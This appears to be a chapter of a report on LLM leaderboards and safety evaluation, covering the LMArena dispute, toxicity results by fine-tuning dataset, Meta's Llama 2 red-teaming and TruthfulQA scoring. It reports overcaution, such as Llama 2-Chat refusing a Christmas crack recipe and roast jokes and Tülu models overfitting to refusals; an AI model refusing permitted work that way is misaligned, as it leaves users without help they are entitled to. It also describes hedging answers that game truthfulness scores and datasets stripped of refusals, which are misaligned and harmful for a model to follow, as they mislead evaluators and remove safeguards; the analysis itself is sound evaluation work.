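LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. The organisers say that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that this policy had been public since March 2024. They say they show the best models more often because users prefer it. They also argue that ArenaHard can't show a gain in human votes, because it has 500 prompts and an AI judge. They put the share of open models at 40.9%, not the claimed 8.8%. The paper's 8.9% covers only models with open data and code as well as weights, and adding the open-weight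 models brings it to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

LMArena correctly points out that the two identical models' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the test revealed no fault in the rating formula. But the overlap also means that luck alone can move a model four places, and a company with many entries can keep its luckiest score.

The advantage of testing several versions of a model and keeping the best depends on how similar the versions are. Singh and colleagues simulated gains of 50 to 100 points, but LMArena replies that these figures came from an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. LMArena's own estimate is 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Luck alone would produce a gain of about that size, because a score based on 3,000 votes has a margin of error of roughly 12 points, and the best of 50 equally good models would therefore score about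 14 points too high. This advantage fades as new votes arrive after the release. Still, in the November 2026 ranking, 11 points would have lifted the tenth model to fourth place.

Fresh votes do not remove the other advantage of testing many versions. If 27 versions really differ, voters will keep preferring the one they liked best. LMArena considers this a benefit, because the test helps the company find its best model. The False Promise study gives a reason to doubt that, since the version people like best may just be the one with the most attractive style. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, was disappointed that the organisers did not address this point in their first replies. He asked for a note beside each top model with the number of versions its developer had tried and their scores.

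Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on private entries, for example three at a time. LMArena promised less than that. It would mark retired models clearly and state explicitly that every developer may test several versions. If a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, LMArena would label the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in.

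### Arena in 2026

The dispute did not reduce the site's influence. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by June 2026 users had cast more than 10 million votes and Arena's annualised revenue had reached $100 million. Arena earns this money by selling detailed performance reports to AI companies and other businesses, so it has a financial interest in good relations with the companies it ranks. That is a reason for more openness about private testing, though it is not evidence that anyone has paid for a higher rank.

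Arena now publishes several rankings, and their results differ. In the November results that IT之家 reported, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was seventh for general conversation but first for building web pages, where voters can see whether the result works. Another ranking scores agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, partly by whether they complete the task. This partly answers the criticism in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) that preference rankings measure how persuasive a model is on typical questions and miss how it performs in long tasks with real consequences. The criticism still applies to the general ranking, where visitors usually have to choose between two answers without checking either.

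## How safe the models were, and what leaderboards showed of it

None of the main leaderboards of 2023 measured how often a model helped with a dangerous request or wrote something hateful. Researchers measured some of this separately and found very large differences between models built from the same base model.

### How a model learns to refuse from examples

SFT uses the same loss for refusals as for any other answer. Training on conversations in which the assistant declines harmful requests makes a refusal more probable after similar requests. Without such conversations, every example teaches the model to do what the prompt asks. A developer who used only SFT therefore set the model's safety policy by choosing its datasets, whether or not they had thought about safety.

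Many of the refusals in public data came from ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained it to avoid toxic output and turn down questionable requests, and users posted some of its refusals online. Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models, which had copied ChatGPT's style but not its knowledge, had also copied its caution. They tested the models on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings for a model to continue, and scored the continuations with an automatic toxicity service. The imitation models were much less toxic than the untuned ones, and became less toxic as the amount of ChatGPT data grew. They counted this as a benefit of imitation because it spares developers the cost of collecting safety data.

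Wang and colleagues measured the effect one dataset at a time with ToxiGen, whose prompts are designed to draw out hateful text about particular groups. They used 500 prompts for each of 14 groups, and a separate classifier marked each output as toxic or not. The table shows their results for LLaMA 13B alongside the same models' ability and chat scores.

| Fine-tuning data | Toxic outputs | Average of five fixed tests | AlpacaEval win rate |
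|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 33.6 | – |
| Code-Alpaca | 92.0% | 32.9 | 15.8% |
| Dolly | 78.9% | 33.9 | 13.7% |
| Flan V2 | 61.4% | 35.1 | 3.2% |
| Alpaca | 58.1% | 30.4 | 21.9% |
| CoT | 43.9% | 39.5 | 6.0% |
| Baize | 41.2% | 30.9 | 21.9% |
| OpenAssistant | 5.2% | 32.6 | 58.1% |
| ShareGPT | 2.5% | 36.3 | 70.5% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 1.2% | 32.5 | 63.1% |
| Human mix | 76.9% | 40.1 | 35.0% |
| Tülu mix | 0.1% | 42.9 | 56.5% |

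Training on ShareGPT almost eliminated toxic output, while training on Dolly hardly changed it. Databricks employees wrote Dolly's examples, which included summaries, poems and answers to everyday questions, and they had little reason to include requests an assistant should decline. Training on Code-Alpaca made the model more toxic. Its examples are programming tasks, and a model trained only to carry out tasks may complete a hateful text more readily than an untuned one.

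The two Alpaca datasets give the clearest evidence that the answers in the training data affect toxicity. They have the same prompts, but LLaMA 13B produced toxic text 58.1% of the time after fine-tuning on text-davinci-003's answers and 1.2% of the time after fine-tuning on GPT-4's. Low toxicity does not require answers from a proprietary model. OpenAssistant's volunteers had instructions to write safety-aware replies, and the model trained on those replies produced toxic text 5.2% of the time.

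A low score on ToxiGen doesn't always mean that a model refuses, since a bland or irrelevant reply also counts as non-toxic. That may be why fine-tuning on CoT halved the rate of toxic replies, even though its worked solutions to reasoning problems probably contain few refusals.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* found that shallow changes were enough to make a model safe on the paper's tests, which fits with how easy refusals are to copy.

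### Caution can get lost in a mix

Combining a safe dataset with others can produce an unsafe model. LLaMA 13B gave toxic outputs 5.2% of the time after training on OpenAssistant alone, but 76.9% after training on the human mix, which contains all of OpenAssistant. OpenAssistant supplies just over half of the mix's answer tokens but only 14% of its examples. The other three datasets mostly train a model to complete a stated task. Wang and colleagues asked each instruct model to complete the ToxiGen prompt, so the test may have resembled those tasks more than it resembled a conversation.

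The average can also hide a failure on one subject. Tülu 7B gave toxic outputs 10.6% of the time overall and 1% of the time or less for six of the 14 groups, but 75.6% of the time for prompts about Native Americans. Those prompts accounted for half of the model's toxic outputs.

Some of the models became more cautious than those they imitated. On the same prompts, Tülu 13B produced toxic text 0.1% of the time, compared with 27.7% for ChatGPT and 10.6% for GPT-4. Wang and colleagues suspect that their models had overfitted to refusals and declined anything even moderately toxic, whereas OpenAI's models balanced refusing against being helpful. If so, the refusals that lowered toxicity extended to some legitimate requests. ToxiGen cannot measure this because every prompt in the selection was meant to produce hateful text.

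### Datasets with the refusals taken out

Some developers didn't want their models to inherit ChatGPT's caution. In *Comparing two training datasets using sqlite-utils*, Willison examined an "unfiltered" version of the WizardLM data, which had 54,974 examples, compared with 70,000 in the original. According to the description of the model trained on it, the creator removed responses containing "alignment / moralizing" to produce a model without built-in alignment, so that others could add whatever kind they wanted, for example with RLHF.

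The argument has some merit. A company building a tool for novelists or doctors may need different limits from ChatGPT's, and removing the copied ones lets it set its own. But adding new safeguards was optional, and few open developers in 2023 had the means to do RLHF. Anyone who downloaded the model before someone added safeguards got one trained on data from which many refusals had been removed.

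MPT-30B-Chat may have been trained on data of this kind, since two of the datasets listed on daking's page have "unfiltered" in their names. One came from the same uploader as the WizardLM file that Willison examined, so the word probably means the same thing for that dataset.

The name of the other, a ShareGPT repository, is a poor guide to how many refusals its data contains. Wang and colleagues used a version labelled "raw" from the same repository, and their models became very cautious, so that version must have kept at least some of ChatGPT's refusals. MosaicML may have used a different file and does not specify one on its page, so it is unclear how many refusals were in MPT-30B-Chat's training data.

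A developer could also remove refusals unintentionally. A refusal is usually neither helpful nor what the user asked for, so the filter MosaicML applied to Anthropic's data for MPT-7B-Instruct probably discarded many of the examples Anthropic had collected to make its models harmless.

### Meta's comparison with Falcon, MPT and Vicuna

When Meta released Llama 2, it published the period's most direct comparison of how open models responded to harmful requests. Meta collected 1,351 single prompts and 623 longer conversations designed to provoke unsafe answers. The requests covered crime, hateful or harmful behaviour (including self-harm), and medical, legal or financial advice that should come from a qualified person.

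Three people rated each answer on a five-point scale. A 5 meant the answer was safe and very helpful, a 3 meant it was safe but unhelpful or otherwise poor, and a 1 meant it was a severe violation. Meta counted an answer as a violation if most raters gave it a 1 or a 2.

Llama 2-Chat's violation rates were similar to or lower than those of the other models. ChatGPT and Falcon had the next lowest rates, followed by MPT and Vicuna. This order differs from the chat rankings, where Vicuna was one of the strongest open models.

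Falcon did well largely because its answers were short. Meta's researchers found that most were only one or two sentences long, which left less room for unsafe content. Falcon and the 34B version of Llama 2-Chat had similar violation rates, 3.88% and 4.45%, but Falcon's average rating was much lower because so many of its answers got a 3. The replies in Baize are also short, so Falcon had probably learned to write short answers rather than cautious ones.

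Falcon did much worse in longer conversations. Meta suggested that it might have had no multi-turn fine-tuning data, but that can't be right if Meta tested the instruct model TII described, because that model was trained on Baize, whose conversations have several exchanges. A more likely cause is that Baize's simulated users asked ordinary questions, which gave the model no practice at sticking to a refusal.

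Vicuna did poorly on Meta's test, even though Wang and colleagues found that training on ShareGPT nearly eliminated toxic output. Their test, ToxiGen, covers only hateful text about groups, while Meta also asked about crime and professional advice. In one of Meta's published examples, about starting a car without a key, Llama 2-Chat and ChatGPT declined and Vicuna gave a long explanation. Training on ShareGPT may have taught Vicuna to avoid slurs but not to recognise a request for help with a crime. Vicuna also wrote longer answers than Falcon, which gave it more opportunities to break a rule.

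Meta warned that the results depend on its choice of prompts, its guidelines and the judgement of individual raters. The comparison also favoured Llama 2-Chat, because Meta had used the same risk categories to write the model's safety training data. The raters agreed less often about models with many violations, such as Vicuna, than about Llama 2-Chat. The test is good evidence that Llama 2-Chat followed Meta's rules better than the SFT-only models, but weaker evidence of how the models would compare under someone else's rules.

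### What Meta did that the open groups had not

Despite this gap, Meta's results suggest that SFT can teach safety. Meta began with SFT, asking annotators to write risky prompts and safe answers to them. The model soon generalised from these examples, and its safe answers were often more detailed than the average annotator's. After a few thousand examples, Meta stopped collecting them and switched to comparisons, in which annotators chose the safest of several answers. The open groups could have collected a few thousand examples too, given that Databricks' employees had written 15,000 for Dolly, but most open datasets lacked a deliberate collection of harmful requests with good replies.

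Meta also had more than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, law and election fraud, try to make the models misbehave, and it trained on what they found. It measured progress by how many prompts per hour one person could write that produced a violation. For the 7B model, this fell from 1.8 to 0.45 over several rounds, or from about one violation every half hour to one every two hours or more. MosaicML and TII gave users of their instruct models no comparable figure.

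### Needless refusals

A model that refused every request would have had no violations in Meta's test, so a safety score means little unless we also know how often the model refuses harmless requests.

Meta trained six versions of its own model with different amounts of safety data, from none to about 100,000 examples, alongside about 900,000 examples for helpfulness. As the amount of safety data increased, the average safety score rose and the average helpfulness score stayed level. Both scores came from Meta's own reward models.

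Needless refusals also increased. On ordinary prompts they remained rare, rising from one case to eight, or 0.05% of the total. But on 210 harmless prompts that contained alarming words, the rate rose from 15% to 27%. One of these prompts asked for a recipe for Christmas crack, a sweet, and Llama 2-Chat refused on the grounds that crack is a dangerous illegal drug.

The change was gradual in another example, in which a user asked for "spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. With 10% of the safety data, the model wrote one and added a reminder to keep it friendly. With 25%, it declined to write anything offensive but offered gentler jokes. With all the data, it wrote no jokes and advised the user to be respectful. The safety reward model scored this last answer 0.93 and the 10% version's answer 0.18, so the training had rewarded the change.

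Llama 2-Chat's rate of needless refusals differed greatly between the two prompt sets. It would almost never have needlessly refused someone asking everyday questions, but it might often have done so to a crime writer or a pharmacist. Meta didn't publish these rates for Falcon, MPT or Vicuna, so its results can't show which model best balanced avoiding unsafe answers with avoiding needless refusals.

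### What TruthfulQA measures

The closest thing to a safety test on the Open LLM Leaderboard was TruthfulQA, which made up a quarter of the average. It has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, in 38 categories such as health, law and politics. Its creators picked questions that GPT-3 tended to get wrong. They expected larger models to do worse, because a model that imitates human text more closely would also repeat more human misconceptions. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which introduced the language model Gopher, reports that TruthfulQA's creators found this pattern in GPT-3 and several other model families.

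The test measures only one kind of honesty, whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. It includes no requests for help with a crime, so a model that would help anyone who asked could still get a perfect score. It also doesn't measure hateful language.

There are several ways to score it, which *No One Size Fits All* (2026) sets out:

- In MC1, one of the listed answers is true, and the model passes if it gives that answer the highest probability. Guessing would score 22.6%, by the calculation in *Scaling Language Models*.
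- In MC2, the version on the leaderboard, the score is the share of probability that goes to true answers.
- In the free-answer version, the model writes a sentence or two. Two other models, trained for the purpose, judge whether the answer is truthful and whether it is informative.

MC2 can give credit for an answer the model would rarely write. Suppose a model gives a listed true answer a probability of 0.01 and a listed false one 0.02. Its score on that question is 0.01 / 0.03, or 33%. If fine-tuning doubles the probability of the true answer, the score becomes 0.02 / 0.04, or 50%. In both cases, at least 96% of the answers the model would write aren't on the list, and the score ignores whether they are true.

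This makes the score sensitive to style. When a question is built on a myth, the true answer often denies or qualifies the myth, and the false one states it confidently. Fine-tuning on careful, qualified answers can make such wording more probable, including in the true answers, without teaching the model any new facts. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) cites an extreme example of how well wording alone can identify the true answer. Turner and Kurzeja built a decision tree, a simple program that applies a series of fixed rules, that scored almost 80% on TruthfulQA without using the questions.

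Hugging Face found that some developers had fine-tuned models on TruthfulQA itself, which could raise the score more directly. A ten-point gain from any of these causes added 2.5 points to a model's leaderboard average, enough to determine many models' rankings.

### Hedging in the free-answer version

The free-answer version tests what a model writes, but a model can avoid falsehoods by saying very little, so the usual score counts only answers that are both truthful and informative. Meta ran this version and ToxiGen on several 7B models before and after fine-tuning. Meta's ToxiGen prompts differed from Wang and colleagues', so the two sets of toxicity rates are not comparable.

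| Model | Truthful | Informative | Both | Toxic outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-7B | 36.72% | 92.04% | 29.13% | 22.32% |
| MPT-7B, instruct version | 35.13% | 94.37% | 29.99% | 16.33% |
| Falcon-7B | 29.01% | 96.08% | 25.95% | 14.53% |
| Falcon-7B, instruct version | 41.00% | 85.68% | 28.03% | 7.89% |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.53% | 93.02% | 33.29% | 21.25% |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 60.59% | 96.45% | 57.04% | 0.00% |

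Fine-tuning raised the combined score for truthfulness and informativeness by less than one point for MPT, about two for Falcon and almost 24 for Llama 2. Falcon's truthfulness score alone rose by 12 points, but about ten of those points came from answers that were truthful but uninformative, which went from 3% of the total to 13%. For Llama 2, the share of such answers fell.

Wang and colleagues' models show the same effect at a larger size. LLaMA 33B trained on ShareGPT gave truthful answers 81.4% of the time, slightly more often than ChatGPT (79.2%). But only 71% of its answers were informative, and its combined score was 52.5%, against ChatGPT's 75.2%. They found that their larger models stated more correct facts but also hedged and refused more, so the combined score improved little with size.

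Scores from different papers are hard to compare even in this version. Meta gave LLaMA 65B a combined score of 48.71%, while Wang and colleagues gave it 31.2%. Each group trained its own judge model, which may explain some of the gap. Wang and colleagues' paper also mistakenly swaps the scores of the untuned 7B and 13B LLaMA models between two tables, so the 13B model has 23.6% in the main table and 26.2% in the full one. Both figures are far below the 60% that the 13B model reached after training on ShareGPT.

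### Whether stronger models were safer

If more capable models had also been safer, a high leaderboard rank would have been indirect evidence of safety. Meta's results for its eight untuned LLaMA and Llama 2 models allow 28 pairwise comparisons. The model with more pretraining compute had the higher free-answer score on TruthfulQA in 26 pairs, but it was less toxic on ToxiGen in only 15, about what chance would give.

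For these base models, TruthfulQA mostly measured the same thing as the ability tests. Its creators had found the reverse pattern in older models. The leaderboard's multiple-choice version may have given different results, but this finding is a reason not to treat a high TruthfulQA score as separate evidence of safety. The leaderboard did not measure toxicity, which was separate from ability.

Fine-tuned models that scored higher on ability tests were not reliably less toxic. The human mix gave LLaMA 13B the second-highest average on Wang and colleagues' five fixed tests but left it almost as toxic as before. GPT4-Alpaca lowered that average slightly and nearly eliminated toxic output. A better base model could even increase toxicity. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on the Tülu mix instead of LLaMA 13B, the five-test average rose, but so did the rate of toxic outputs, from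 0.1% to 18.7%. At 7B, the toxicity rate rose from 10.6% to 39.9%.

Preference scores reflected safety somewhat better. Among the 14 versions of LLaMA 13B that Wang and colleagues trained, the four that won more than half of their AlpacaEval comparisons had toxicity rates of 5.2% or less, while the other ten had rates above 41%. This is probably because long, polished answers and refusals came from the same sources, mainly ChatGPT, GPT-4 and OpenAssistant's volunteers.

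That link depended on the data those models happened to share. If a developer deleted the refusals from ShareGPT and kept the long answers, GPT-4 probably wouldn't score the resulting model lower, because most AlpacaEval prompts are ordinary requests. The link was also narrow. Vicuna did well with voters and AI judges, and its training data came from a source that taught LLaMA 13B to avoid hateful text, but it was among the worst models in Meta's test of harmful requests.
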